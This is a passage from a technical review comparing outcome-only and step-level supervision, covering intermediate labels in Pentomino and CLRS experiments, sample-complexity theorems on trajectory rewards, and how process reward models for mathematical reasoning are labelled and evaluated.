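The network has two parts. The lower part divides the image into 64 squares and produces 11 numbers for each, and the upper part takes all 704 numbers as input and outputs a yes-or-no answer. In the version with intermediate labels, the lower part learns to identify the shape in each square or mark the square as empty. In the other version, both parts learn from the final answer alone.

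| Test error | 20,000 images | 40,000 images | 80,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part network with labels on squares | 30.7% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Two-part network, answers only | 48.6% | 36.0% | 12.4% |
| Larger two-part network, answers only | not reported | not reported | 6.7% |
| Standard convolutional network, answers only | 49.8% | 49.8% | 49.8% |

Most of the general-purpose methods tested, including decision trees and support vector machines, stayed close to 50 per cent at every training-set size. The two-part network learned from answers alone, but slowly. Its error was lower with intermediate labels on 20,000 images than without them on 40,000, and lower with them on 40,000 than without them on 80,000. Adding the labels therefore reduced error more than doubling the number of images did. This comparison is cleaner than the one on bAbI because the layout of the network stays the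 same, although each image comes with 64 extra labels.

Training on answers alone can fail because the answers contain too little information, or because the training method uses that information poorly. Gülçehre and Bengio favoured the second explanation, though they thought that labels also reduced overfitting. Each half of the task was easy by itself. The lower part of the network learned the shapes perfectly in one pass through 40,000 labelled images, and a simple network given the kind of shape in each square learned the comparison in very few passes. The difficulty came from learning both at once, much as in the parity problem of the previous section.

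Even after about a million new images, each used only once, a network trained on answers had an error of 27.5 per cent. That is worse than the 12.4 per cent from 80,000 images used 20 times each, although the two networks had different settings. The two-part network made no errors on its training images at any of the three sizes, but the rules it learned gave wrong answers for many other images.

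Gülçehre and Bengio also trained the network with intermediate labels for the first pass through the data and with final answers alone after that. Its test error was 39 per cent after the first pass and reached zero 18 passes later, so the network needed the labels only at the start. This result doesn't separate the two explanations, because the network learned a great deal about the shapes in that first pass.

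Ramapuram and Webb (2018) ran the missing test in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*. They trained a generic network with five small layers on the final answers, using methods that had since become common. These included batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network on a steady scale, and Adam, which adjusts the size of each weight's updates. The network had 98.5 per cent fewer weights than the original. Its error was 1 per cent with the set of 80,000 images, and it solved the task completely with 486,000. Their copy of the original network also made progress once they trained it for more than 1,000 passes.

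So the answers contained enough information at 80,000 images, and the obstacle was poor training. Ramapuram and Webb do not give results for 20,000 or 40,000 images, so the labels may still save data at those sizes. None of these experiments combined the newer training methods with the labels, and doing so might have required even fewer images.

Ramapuram and Webb then proposed a harder task, All-Pairs, in which a network must decide whether all the symbols in an image can be matched in pairs of the same type. With eight symbols of four types, no run of any standard network exceeded 92 per cent accuracy after 100 million images. The two halves of the task were again easy to learn separately. A small network learned to tell 18 symbols apart from 350,000 samples, and another network could easily give the answer from a count of each type of symbol in the image.

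TypeNet, a network proposed as a solution, compares every part of the image with a set of learned patterns and adds up the matches. In its usual form, it reached 100 per cent accuracy from answers alone after about 48 million training images. With 14 symbols of seven types, even TypeNet never exceeded 98 per cent. Better training methods had solved the Pentomino task, but learning two linked steps from one answer remained difficult in general.

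### Networks that imitate algorithms

Sorting a list or finding the shortest route takes a definite series of steps, all of which a computer can record. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) collects such records for classical algorithms from a standard textbook and calls the intermediate states hints. A typical network represents each item as a point in a graph, and the points exchange messages in rounds. After each round the network predicts the next hint. Its training loss is the error in the final output plus the errors in all the hints. Researchers usually train on lists or graphs of up to 16 items and test on 64, to see whether the network has learned a method that works at any size.

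*SALSA-CLRS* (2023) notes that several studies found no clear benefit from hints, although hints might be expected to help most in this setting, where they are free, exact and complete. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) give results for 18 algorithms with and without hints. Even the usual network scored higher without hints than with them on 12 of the 18, though often by a small margin.

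They then added a stage of computation to the network without hints. Networks with hints already have this stage because they feed their predictions back into the next round. The change required no labels for intermediate steps and raised the number of wins to 14. Four of those wins are on sorting algorithms, which all share the same answer-only model, so the margin is a little less impressive than it looks.

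Rodionov and Prokhorenkova added a training signal for sorting that needs no record of the steps. Any comparison-based method treats two lists the same way if their items have the same relative order, so the signal makes the network's internal states similar for such pairs. The sorting score rose from 90.7 to 98.7 per cent, while the standard networks with hints scored 32 to 80 per cent.

A method called Hint-ReLIC uses hints more effectively by training the network to ignore changes that should not affect the current step. For example, when bubble sort compares two items, changing any of the others should make no difference to that step. Hint-ReLIC scored higher than both of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's new versions on 10 of the 17 algorithms for which all three have results. The largest gap was on the Floyd–Warshall algorithm for shortest routes, at 72 per cent against 42. Hints can therefore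 still help a lot on some tasks, but simply training the network to predict them often fails to produce this benefit.

One reason is that the recorded steps may suit a conventional program better than a neural network. Insertion sort compares one pair of items at a time, whereas a network whose points all exchange messages can compare many pairs at once. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found that their network trained without hints settled almost all of its output in the first few rounds. Under the theory in the previous section, a final answer can be easier to learn than the steps someone else took to reach it.

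A network may also learn to produce the answer without following the hints. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the benchmark's standard network on lists of 16 numbers. The output error fell quickly over 1,000 updates, while the hint error hardly changed. They then applied the output layer, which is normally used only after the last round, after each earlier round. After four rounds, it already gave a fully sorted list for 32 of 64 test inputs. Insertion sort itself did not finish any of them before step 14.

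The network was evidently finding the answer by a shortcut instead of following the algorithm. The test cannot show what the shortcut was, and the run was short, at 1,000 updates compared with the maximum of 10,000 that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova allowed. They found that networks trained with hints learned some of the algorithm's sequential order but not how the hints related to the final output.

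Mylonas and Spyropoulos next built a network that cannot bypass the steps. Each position in the list has one of six roles, such as "the item now being inserted". After every round, the network must reduce its internal state to these roles, so it cannot store a partly finished answer. Labels give the correct role and number at every position, and the network receives the result of each comparison between neighbours. After training on lists of 16, it sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers correctly. The share of lists sorted perfectly is a stricter measure than the benchmark's score, which is the share of items placed correctly. If errors were independent, a network that placed 98.7 per cent of items correctly would sort fewer than half of all 64-item lists perfectly.

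The result depended on one more label, given to a central unit, that marked whether the current insertion had finished. Without it, the network sorted no lists, even of length 16. The label added no new information, because the unit already received everything it needed to make the decision, and the role labels also change when an insertion ends. It helped by making an existing pattern easier to learn.

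### When labels replace data and when architecture replaces labels

These experiments can show that answers contain enough information, but they can't easily show the opposite, because a better network may succeed where every known one has failed. When a new network succeeds with the same answers, as on the Pentomino task, the earlier failure was due to the method. With 1,000 bAbI questions, the performance gap between training on answers and training with supporting facts seemed to come from a shortage of data until Dehghani and colleagues closed it on average, though their network still failed 3 of the 20 tasks.

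Labels saved the most data where the network could carry out the labelled step and had to use the result. A Memory Network has to answer from the sentences it has looked up, and the upper part of the Pentomino network receives only the lower part's output. In both cases, a correct intermediate result makes the rest of the task easy. The standard sorting network can carry other information from round to round, so it can reach the answer without getting the hints right. Forcing it through the labelled states made the labels useful but limited the network to insertion sort.

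An architecture can contain much of the same knowledge as a set of labels for intermediate steps, which matters when comparing the two remedies. TypeNet is built to count patterns, which is most of what All-Pairs requires, and the six roles in the sorting network describe the sorting algorithm almost completely. The small network that solved the Pentomino task is better evidence that labels can be unnecessary, because its design contains nothing about shapes or squares.

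A program generated every label in these experiments, so 64 labels per image cost no more than one. When people have to write or check the steps, the labels may cost more than is saved by halving the number of examples, but probably less than is saved by cutting it by a factor of 20. An improvement in architecture or training adds no cost per example and can often be reused for other tasks.

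## Whether grading each step is statistically necessary

A language model that trains on its own attempts has a record of every step and lacks only the grades for those steps. Jia and colleagues prove that learning from only the total reward of each attempt requires at most polynomially more attempts than learning from the reward of every step. The extra factor is at most a fixed power of the number of steps *H*, such as *H* or *H*³, rather than an exponential such as 2^*H*.

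The theorem assumes that the data cover the relevant steps, the total reward is a sum over steps, the learner's candidate reward rules include the true one, and computation is unlimited. For long reasoning with an all-or-nothing reward, these assumptions either fail or hold in a way that makes the theorem of little use.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

In the theorem, each step earns a reward that depends only on the current situation and the step taken. The rewards add up to a total between 0 and 1. A fixed policy has produced *n* attempts, and the data contain every step of each attempt but only the total reward *R*. From a class ℛ of candidate reward rules, the learner picks the rule *r̂* that minimises

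Σ (*r̂*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + … + *r̂*(*s*_H, *a*_H) − *R*)²,

where the outer sum runs over half of the attempts. It then uses *r̂* to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and passes the result to any training method that expects step rewards.

A small example shows how to infer the value of single steps from totals. A system first either searches or relies on memory, then either checks its result or skips the check.

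| Attempt | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Search, check | 0.7 |
| Search, skip | 0.4 |
| Memory, check | 0.5 |

The first two attempts differ only in the second step, so checking is worth 0.3 more than skipping. The first and third differ only in the first step, so searching is worth 0.2 more than memory. An attempt that uses memory and skips the check, which the data do not include, would therefore earn 0.2. If skipping earns nothing, the separate rewards are 0.4 for searching, 0.2 for memory and 0.3 for checking. If the reward for skipping is unknown, the learner could add 0.1 to both first-step rewards and subtract 0.1 from both second-step rewards without changing any total. This ambiguity does not affect which attempt is best.

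The method works because different attempts share some of the same steps. If the system had always checked after searching and always skipped the check after using memory, it would be impossible to separate the effects of the two steps from the totals.

### The error bound

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the fitted rule satisfies, for every policy *π*,

|*J*_r̂(*π*) − *J*(*π*)| ≤ constant × *H*^(3/2) × √(*C* log(|ℛ|/*δ*) / *n*).

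*J*(*π*) is the average total reward the policy earns, and *J*_r̂(*π*) is the average the fitted rule predicts. |ℛ| is the number of candidate rules, and *C* measures how well the data cover the steps *π* takes. Reducing the error to *ε* takes on the order of *H*³*C* log(|ℛ|/*δ*)/*ε*² attempts, so going from ten steps to fifty requires 125 times as many if *C* and |ℛ| stay the same.

Errors on separate steps can cancel, so it is not obvious that such a bound should exist. A fitted rule might overrate one step by 0.3, underrate the next by 0.3, and still match every total in the data. A new policy could combine the steps differently, so that the errors no longer cancel.

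The proof rules this out for situations that the data visit often. The next step depends only on the current situation, so attempts that reach the same situation by different routes continue in the same range of ways. If the error before that situation varied widely from one route to another, no single error afterwards could cancel it every time, and some totals would be wrong. Accurate totals therefore force the error before each common situation to be nearly constant, and likewise the error after it. Situations without this property are rare in the data, and *π* visits them at most *C* times as often. Adding up the effects over all steps gives

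E_π[*f*²] ≤ constant × *H*³ × *C* × E_data[*f*²],

up to logarithms, where *f* is the fitted rule's error on the total of one attempt. The square root of *H*³ is the *H*^(3/2) in the bound.

### How large the polynomial factor is

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how many attempts are needed when only each attempt's total reward is known. Each step's reward ranges from 0 to 1, so the total over *H* steps can reach *H*. With this scaling, on the order of *H*⁴*C*/*ε*² attempts are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and some problems require on the order of *H*⁴/*ε*². When each step's reward is known, the corresponding lower bound is *H*³/*ε*².

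Their hard case is a chain with one situation at each step and two options to choose from. A learner that saw step rewards would have to make *H* separate comparisons, each accurate to within about *ε*/*H*. This would take on the order of (*H*/*ε*)² attempts in total, since each attempt provides data for all the comparisons. If the learner sees only the total reward, the noise can be *H* times as large as the noise in one step's reward. For this chain, that multiplies the number of attempts needed by *H*², or 2,500 at fifty steps, bringing it to the order of *H*⁴/*ε*². Although the increase is polynomial, it can still require far too many attempts in practice. The gap is smaller in labels than in attempts, since grading every step of an attempt takes *H* labels and grading the total takes one.

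Ren and Xie find the same dependence on *H* when the only labels are people's choices between two attempts, apart from constants that depend on how reliably people prefer the better attempt.

### Covering steps and covering whole attempts

The coefficient *C* compares how often the new policy and the data policy take each step:

*C* = the largest value of P_π(*s*, *a*) / P_data(*s*, *a*) over all situations and steps.

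A second coefficient compares whole attempts instead of single steps, and it can be exponentially larger. Suppose a task has twenty steps with two options each, earlier choices do not affect later situations, and the data policy chooses at random. A new policy that always takes the first option takes each of its steps twice as often as the data policy did, so *C* is 2. But it produces its one complete attempt 2²⁰ times as often, or about a million, which is the second coefficient. Jia and colleagues were able to replace this larger coefficient with *C*.

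This improvement depends on different attempts passing through the same situations. When a language model writes its reasoning, the situation is all the text so far, so two attempts never share a situation again once they differ by a word. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients are essentially the same at the token level.

Whole-attempt coverage can still be adequate where the model already succeeds fairly often. A new policy that reproduces only the old policy's successful attempts makes each of them 1/*P* times as likely, where *P* is the pass rate. *C* would then be about 2.9 in the earlier ten-step example and 194 in the fifty-step version. Coverage therefore worsens exponentially as the task gets longer, unless the steps become more reliable.

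The basic method also needs good coverage of every policy that training might produce, because an uncovered policy could look better than it is. Jia and colleagues show that some methods need good coverage of only the best policy, because these methods judge uncertain policies pessimistically.

One way to make attempts overlap is to treat texts with the same meaning as one situation. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, does this and still concludes that the equivalence theorem does not apply to long chains, because coverage worsens exponentially with length. In his model, at most a share *η* of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step survives each later step. Telling the two apart from final outcomes then takes at least

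(1 − *e*)² / (*η*^(*H* − *t*) × Δ²)

attempts when the surviving difference is small, where *t* is the position of the step, Δ² is the initial difference and *e* is the permitted testing error. With *η* = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million attempts are enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With *η* = 0.7, the limit is 32.

This obstacle is weaker than it seems, because the bound covers only tests that use outcomes alone, and Emadi's learner can also see all the intermediate situations. It could estimate how each situation leads to the next and use outcomes only to value the last ones. And when a step's effect on the outcome has almost vanished, misjudging that step barely lowers the average reward. Recognising which texts are equivalent is the harder problem, and the model assumes the learner can already do it.

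### When the reward is all or nothing

A right-or-wrong verdict can be written as a sum of step rewards by giving the last step the verdict as its reward and every other step zero. This satisfies the premise, but these step rewards give a learner no more information than the verdict does, so the two kinds of supervision are trivially equivalent. Human labels on the correctness of each step, such as those of Lightman and colleagues, contain different information, and the theorem does not show that they are unnecessary.

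If each step's reward instead records whether that step is correct, and success requires every step to be correct, the verdict is a product:

*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*_H.

Ren and Xie prove that learning from verdicts on the final answer alone can take on the order of 2^*H* attempts, even when single-step coverage is as good as *C* = 2. For example, suppose a combination lock has *H* dials, each with one right position and one wrong one, and the data policy sets them at random. Nearly every attempt fails, and each failure rules out only one of the 2^*H* combinations, whereas a grade on every dial would reveal the whole combination in one attempt. In their worst case, getting within one-eighth of the best possible success rate takes more than 2^(*H* − 2) attempts, or about 262,000 for twenty steps.

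Taking logarithms to turn the product into a sum does not help here, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Ren and Xie measure the loss of information with a coefficient *κ*, the largest possible ratio of the squared differences between two sets of step rewards to the squared difference between the outcomes they produce. For the lock, *κ* is at least 2^(*H* − 1), because changing the right position of one dial affects the outcome only if all the other dials are right. They also define a coefficient for the information lost in planning. If both coefficients are moderate, a polynomial number of attempts is enough under some further conditions on how the step rewards combine.

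A trained model seldom guesses at random. If it gets 90 per cent of steps right, it succeeds in 12 per cent of its attempts at a twenty-step task, and final-answer grades are far more informative than in the worst case. The demand for data still grows exponentially with the number of steps, but with a base of 1/0.9 instead of 2.

Fitting a sum to this kind of task can also reward the wrong behaviour. Emadi describes a 100-step process in which each step is correct 99 per cent of the time. Its expected score is 99 out of 100, but only 37 per cent of attempts have every step correct.

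Real reasoning often lies between a sum and a product because later steps can repair errors. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which a model trained only on outcomes must encode information about which steps are correct. The outcome must be hard to predict before the reasoning begins, the trained model must seldom get it wrong, and the correctness of the steps must largely determine it. When later steps often repair errors, the outcome depends less on whether each step is correct, so the guarantee is weaker.

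### The right reward rule and enough computation

The theorem also requires ℛ to contain the true reward rule. A larger class is more likely to contain it, and the number of attempts needed grows only with log |ℛ|, but log |ℛ| can be huge. A reward model with a million adjustable 16-bit numbers has up to 2^16,000,000 settings, so log |ℛ| is about 11 million. Finer measures of complexity may give much smaller figures, and trained networks often do better than such bounds suggest, but the theorem gives no practical guarantee for a model of this size.

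Finding the best rule in the class is a separate difficulty. Least squares is easy to solve when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. When the reward is modeled by a neural network, training may stop at a rule that fits the totals worse than the best one in the class.

Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in practice between supervising each step and supervising only the final answer "likely stems from algorithmic limitations". That is reasonable where their premises hold, but it doesn't imply that current algorithms are close to removing the gap. GRPO, for example, never fits step rewards.

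### Learners that gather their own data

The equivalence theorem assumes data collected in advance, whereas reinforcement learning usually collects new attempts as the policy changes. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that on the order of *C*_cov *d* *H*³/*ε*² attempts are enough in this setting, up to logarithmic factors. Here *d* measures the complexity of the candidate rules, and *C*_cov is the coverage that the best possible data set would provide. This is within about a factor of *H* of the corresponding guarantee with step rewards.

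The algorithm has to choose the reward rule and the policy's values together. A two-step example shows what can go wrong if it fits the rewards first.

| Rule | First step | Second step, option A | Second step, option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| False rule | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Both rules predict a total of 0.39 for option B, so attempts that use B cannot distinguish them. A learner that adopts the false rule rates B best and keeps choosing it, so it never tries A, whose total of 0.40 would show that the rule is false. Chen and colleagues avoid this by favouring the most optimistic combination of rewards and values that fits the data. The best total is 0.40 under the true rule and 0.39 under the false one, so their learner favours the true rule and tries A. The general algorithm requires a difficult optimisation, but a simpler version works when each step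 fully determines the next situation, as it does for a model writing text without tools.

They also found an exponential gap in a problem with only two steps. The learner picks a direction *a* in a space of *d* dimensions and tries to match a hidden direction *v*. The two step rewards are

*r*₁ = (1 + *a*·*v* + bonus)/3,  *r*₂ = (1 − *a*·*v*)/3,

where *a*·*v* measures how closely the directions agree, and the bonus is positive only when the learner has picked *v* itself. Either reward shows how close a guess came, and a learner that sees them needs on the order of *d*²/*ε*² attempts. In the total, the *a*·*v* terms cancel and leave (2 + bonus)/3. Every wrong guess earns the same average total, so the learner has to try the directions more or less one at a time. In their construction, a space of 100 dimensions can hold over 600 million candidate directions.

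This result is consistent with their upper bound because each direction leads to a separate situation, which makes *C*_cov as large as the number of directions. Step rewards help because the learner can use the directions it has tried to infer the value of those it hasn't. The pattern that makes this possible cancels out in the total, and the gap comes from that cancellation rather than from the length of the task.

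### A claimed gap in learning verifiers

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims a more modest advantage for step labels. The task is to learn a verifier that judges whether a solution of *n* steps reaches the right answer. Guo claims that a learner with only final labels needs about *n*/ln *n* times as many examples as one with a label on every step. The factor would be 6.7 for twenty steps and 21.7 for a hundred.

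The claim assumes chain non-redundancy, which means that the class of models that write the solutions includes two that give the same answers equally often but differ in their intermediate steps. Guo argues that without this assumption, the final answer would provide as much information as the steps, and the advantage would disappear. The assumption is plausible for language models, which can reach one answer in many ways.

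The proof does not establish the gap. For *m* examples and a complexity measure *d*, the thesis gives these bounds on the verifier's error:

with step labels, at most *d n* ln(*m*/*n*)/*m*;

with final labels, at least *d n* ln(*m*)/*m*.

These differ only in their logarithms. With twenty steps and a million examples, the ratio is about 1.3 instead of 6.7. The longer proof in the appendix uses a weaker lower bound without the logarithm. It guarantees only that the ratio of errors exceeds a constant divided by ln *m*, which does not establish that step labels help.

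Guo also reports measuring a ratio of 4.8 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The formula predicts 5.4 for the average solution length of 14.3 steps. This is some evidence that step labels save examples, but a rule of *n*/3 would fit this one figure equally well. As Guo points out, even a correct proof of the *n*/ln *n* gap would not contradict Jia and colleagues, because their equivalence allows for polynomial factors.

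### Why the results on hidden steps do not conflict

According to the earlier theorems on hidden steps, showing the learner the full working can reduce the number of examples needed by a factor as large as the number of steps. In those theorems, the learner lacks different information from what it lacks in the equivalence theorem.

| Setting | The learner sees | The learner lacks | Possible cost |
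|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning from answers | questions and right answers | the expert's steps | up to a factor of order *T* |
| Jia and colleagues | all steps of each attempt and a total | rewards on steps | polynomial in *H*, with good coverage |
| Ren and Xie, all-or-nothing reward | all steps of each attempt and a verdict | rewards on steps | up to order 2^*H* attempts |

In the supervised setting, every step is correct by assumption, so the learner can copy each one. In the setting of Jia and colleagues, the steps come from a policy that may be making mistakes, and the learner is not told which ones to copy. It can still compare attempts that share steps, as in the search-and-check example. If the steps were hidden, it would have only a list of totals and could not make this comparison.

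The second and third rows apply to a language model trained with GRPO on its own attempts. The model has its own steps and a verdict, so the theorems about missing working do not directly determine how many attempts it needs. The first row applies to a model trained to give answers without seeing any worked solutions, and the equivalence theorem does not help in that case.

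## Two meanings of a good step: correct, or useful for reaching the answer

A reward for a step can measure whether the step is correct or whether it is useful. A step is correct if it follows from the question and the steps before it. It is useful if it raises the chance that the attempt ends in the right answer, meaning its advantage is positive. The theorems on step rewards take the reward as given, but anyone who builds a process reward model has to decide what it should score. The available labels mix the two meanings in different proportions.

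Suppose a student has to reduce 16/64 to lowest terms. Writing 16/64 = 160/640 is a valid step, but it doesn't bring the student closer to the answer. Crossing out the two sixes gives the right answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid and would wrongly turn 13/34 into 1/4 as well.

In the earlier ten-step example, the two meanings agree because every step is necessary and no later step repairs an error. They can differ when attempts can contain unnecessary steps, recover from mistakes or reach the answer by luck. Usefulness, unlike correctness, also depends on which model continues the attempt. The correct opening of a difficult proof may be very useful to a strong model but useless to a weak one that can't finish the argument.

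Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the name "process reward model" for a model that judges whether the current step is correct. They call a model that predicts eventual success a value model. Many other papers call both process reward models.

### Human grades

Lightman and colleagues' grading instructions covered both meanings. Graders marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. In an early phase, when graders chose among alternative next steps and could write their own, solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were sensible but made little progress.

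The team collected nearly 1.1 million labels. Discarding those used only for quality control or from unfinished tasks left the 800,000 mentioned earlier, which cover 75,000 solutions. Before starting, each grader had to agree with the researchers on at least 75 per cent of a set of trial questions. Graders saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, since a reference solution might have biased them towards one route.

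To test the process reward model, Lightman and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems. The reward model chose the solution it scored highest, and a program checked that solution's final answer. The chosen answers were correct on 78.2 per cent of problems, a higher share than with an outcome reward model or a majority vote, and the gap widened as the number of solutions grew. By 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, a model with 7 billion weights reached 87.1 per cent on the same kind of problem by a majority vote over eight attempts.

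Distinguishing valid steps from steps that make progress had almost no effect on this test. When a solution's score was the product of its step scores, counting neutral steps as good gave 78.2 per cent and counting them as bad gave 77.4, a difference of four problems. When the score was the lowest step score, counting them as good gave 77.6 per cent and counting them as bad gave 77.8. The effect was small because a finished solution with a right answer must have made progress somewhere, and neutral steps do it no harm. Neutral steps would matter more to a model that is still deciding what to write next.

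### Step grades and verdicts on identical data

The large test does not compare the two kinds of supervision fairly. The outcome model learned from 100 random solutions per problem, a much larger set, while the human labels were mainly on convincing wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, in which their large process reward model took the place of the human graders. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained three reward models on each set. Only the labels differed:

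- grades on each step from the large model, up to the first error;
- one grade per solution from the large model, which counted a solution as correct only if no step looked wrong;
- an automatic check of the final answer.

Step grades gave the best selection among 500 solutions at every data set size. Single grades per solution from the large model also worked noticeably better than the answer check, which passes solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Part of the gap between step grades and answer checking therefore comes from more accurate verdicts, and the rest comes from knowing where the error is. Comparing the large model's two kinds of grade isolates this second effect.

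Lightman and colleagues think locating the first mistake makes credit assignment easier, particularly on hard problems, where a verdict of "wrong" alone adds little. The trend with data size may also explain why Uesato and colleagues found similar answer accuracy under both kinds of supervision in their smaller study of grade-school problems. A few step grades and many verdicts gave similar results here too.

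The choice of solutions to grade also mattered. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and the wrong solutions it scored highest made up 80 per cent of the training set. Lightman and colleagues estimate that each solution chosen this way was as useful for training as 2.6 chosen at random. Retraining the small model during collection should have helped further, but the process became unstable for reasons they could not identify.

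A model trained on human step labels assigned all the grades in this experiment. The results are good evidence about a consistent grader, but human graders make different mistakes, so the advantage might be smaller or larger with them.

### Counting successful continuations

A computer can also produce step labels without human graders. A model continues the solution several times from the end of a given step, and a program checks each final answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) sets out the two usual ways to turn *K* continuations into a label:

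soft label = (number of continuations with the right answer) / *K*

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation has the right answer, and 0 otherwise.

The soft label estimates the value after the step, so this method measures how useful the step is to the model that writes the continuations. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) built a training set this way for a reward model that scores steps. Reinforcement learning with these step rewards raised the score of the open model Mistral-7B on MATH from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent. Also using the reward model to choose among Mistral-7B's answers raised the score to 43.5 per cent.

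Testing each step takes *K* continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the total with OmegaPRM, a method that looks only for the first error. According to *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), this is enough because a process reward model can learn well from the position of the first error alone. OmegaPRM tests a step halfway through a wrong solution. If any continuation from there succeeds, it searches the second half next, and otherwise the first. When *K* is eight, a 16-step solution then takes about four tests and 32 continuations, instead of 16 tests and 128 continuations. OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations in a tree so that later searches can reuse them.

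The search assumes that no continuation succeeds after an error and that some continuation succeeds before it. Both assumptions can fail badly, as the ten-step and fifty-step examples show. The table gives the share of first steps that receive a false hard label from eight continuations, when each later step is right 90 per cent of the time.

| | Correct step, label "wrong" | Wrong step, label "correct" |
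|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, no repair | 2% | 0% |
| Fifty steps, no repair | 96% | 0% |
| Ten steps, half of errors repaired | under 0.1% | 95% |
| Fifty steps, half of errors repaired | 51% | 28% |

When a step is judged by whether the model goes on to reach the right answer, a correct first step on a long task usually looks wrong because the model makes a mistake later. On a short task where the model often corrects itself, a wrong first step nearly always looks correct. Running more continuations makes correct steps less likely to look wrong, but it also makes wrong steps more likely to look correct.

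Soft labels avoid the sharp cut-off. In the ten-step case with repairs, they average 0.63 after a correct first step and 0.32 after a wrong one. But a correct step in a harder problem could also have a label of 0.32. Soft labels are also noisy, with a standard error of about 0.17 for eight continuations. In the original ten-step example, a correct first step raises the chance of success by only 0.04.

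### How sampled labels perform in practice

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared step labels from continuations, a judge model and people. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once using eight continuations per step and once by having a Qwen model with 72 billion weights read each solution and judge its steps. The human labels came from Lightman and colleagues.

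They tested the resulting reward models in two ways. On ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions, a model must find the first wrong step in each solution or state that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them. In the other test, the model picked one of eight answers to each problem, and they averaged the results over seven sets of problems.

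| Source of step labels | Solutions | Finding the first error (F1) | Picking one of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The order on one test is the reverse of the order on the other, but the differences in picking answers are too small to take that ranking seriously. A plain majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2 per cent. A lead of 16 points in finding errors brought no benefit in picking answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model writing the solutions often reached right answers through flawed steps. A reward model that scores those steps leniently can still pick the right answer, while one that penalises them may pick a wrong one.

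The gap between 46.5 and 40.1 is the cleanest evidence about the labels, since the solutions were the same in both cases. The human-labelled set came from different problems and a different model, so its lead may not be due to the labels alone.

Sampled labels did worst on hard problems. On grade-school problems they gave the best reward model of the three, with an F1 of 74.0 compared with 68.2 for human labels. On olympiad problems, the model trained on them passed only 41.3 per cent of fully correct solutions, compared with 87.3 per cent for human labels. One would expect this if correct steps in difficult training problems were often labelled "wrong" because the continuations failed. A model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels had the opposite fault, passing 93.8 per cent of the correct olympiad solutions but finding only 7.4 per cent of the errors.

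Zhang and colleagues removed many of the mistakes by keeping a solution only if the judge and the continuations agreed on where its first error was. This left about 40 per cent of the data, but a reward model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. In a larger experiment, hard and soft labels performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were substantially better afterwards. This is probably because a filtered hard label mostly reflects whether the step is correct, whereas a soft label still varies with how difficult the remaining work is.

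### Rewards for progress

Usefulness can be the right thing to measure when a system has to choose its next step, because reaching the answer may matter more than a grader's approval. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that the reward for a step should then be its advantage, meaning the change it makes in the chance of a right answer, rather than the chance itself. Under this rule, writing 16/64 as 160/640 gets no reward, however easy the problem is from there.

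The paper measures progress with a separate model, the prover, that continues the attempt. If the prover always fails or always succeeds, every step has a measured progress of zero. In the fifty-step example, even a correct first step raises the system's own chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent, which would take a great many continuations to detect. Searching with models trained to predict progress was over 8 per cent more accurate than searching with outcome reward models, and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient.

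Jia and colleagues prove that advantages are safe rewards in a precise sense. Take any policy *μ*, good or bad, and pay each step its advantage under *μ*. For any other policy *π*, the average total payment is then

*J*(*π*) − *J*(*μ*),

where *J* is the average true reward. The second term does not depend on *π*, so the policy that earns the most in advantages also earns the most true reward. When nothing outside the model is random, this follows from the cancellation of intermediate values described earlier.

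Raw values have no such guarantee. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, a system first chooses route B or route C and then makes one more choice. The best second choice earns 1 on route B and 2/3 on route C. But *μ* chooses badly on both, earning 0 on B and 1/2 on C, and it normally takes route B.

| | Step 1 | Step 2, best finish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route B, true reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
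| Route C, true reward | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Route B, values under *μ* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Route C, values under *μ* | 1/2 | 2/3 | 7/6 |
| Route B, advantages under *μ* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Route C, advantages under *μ* | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

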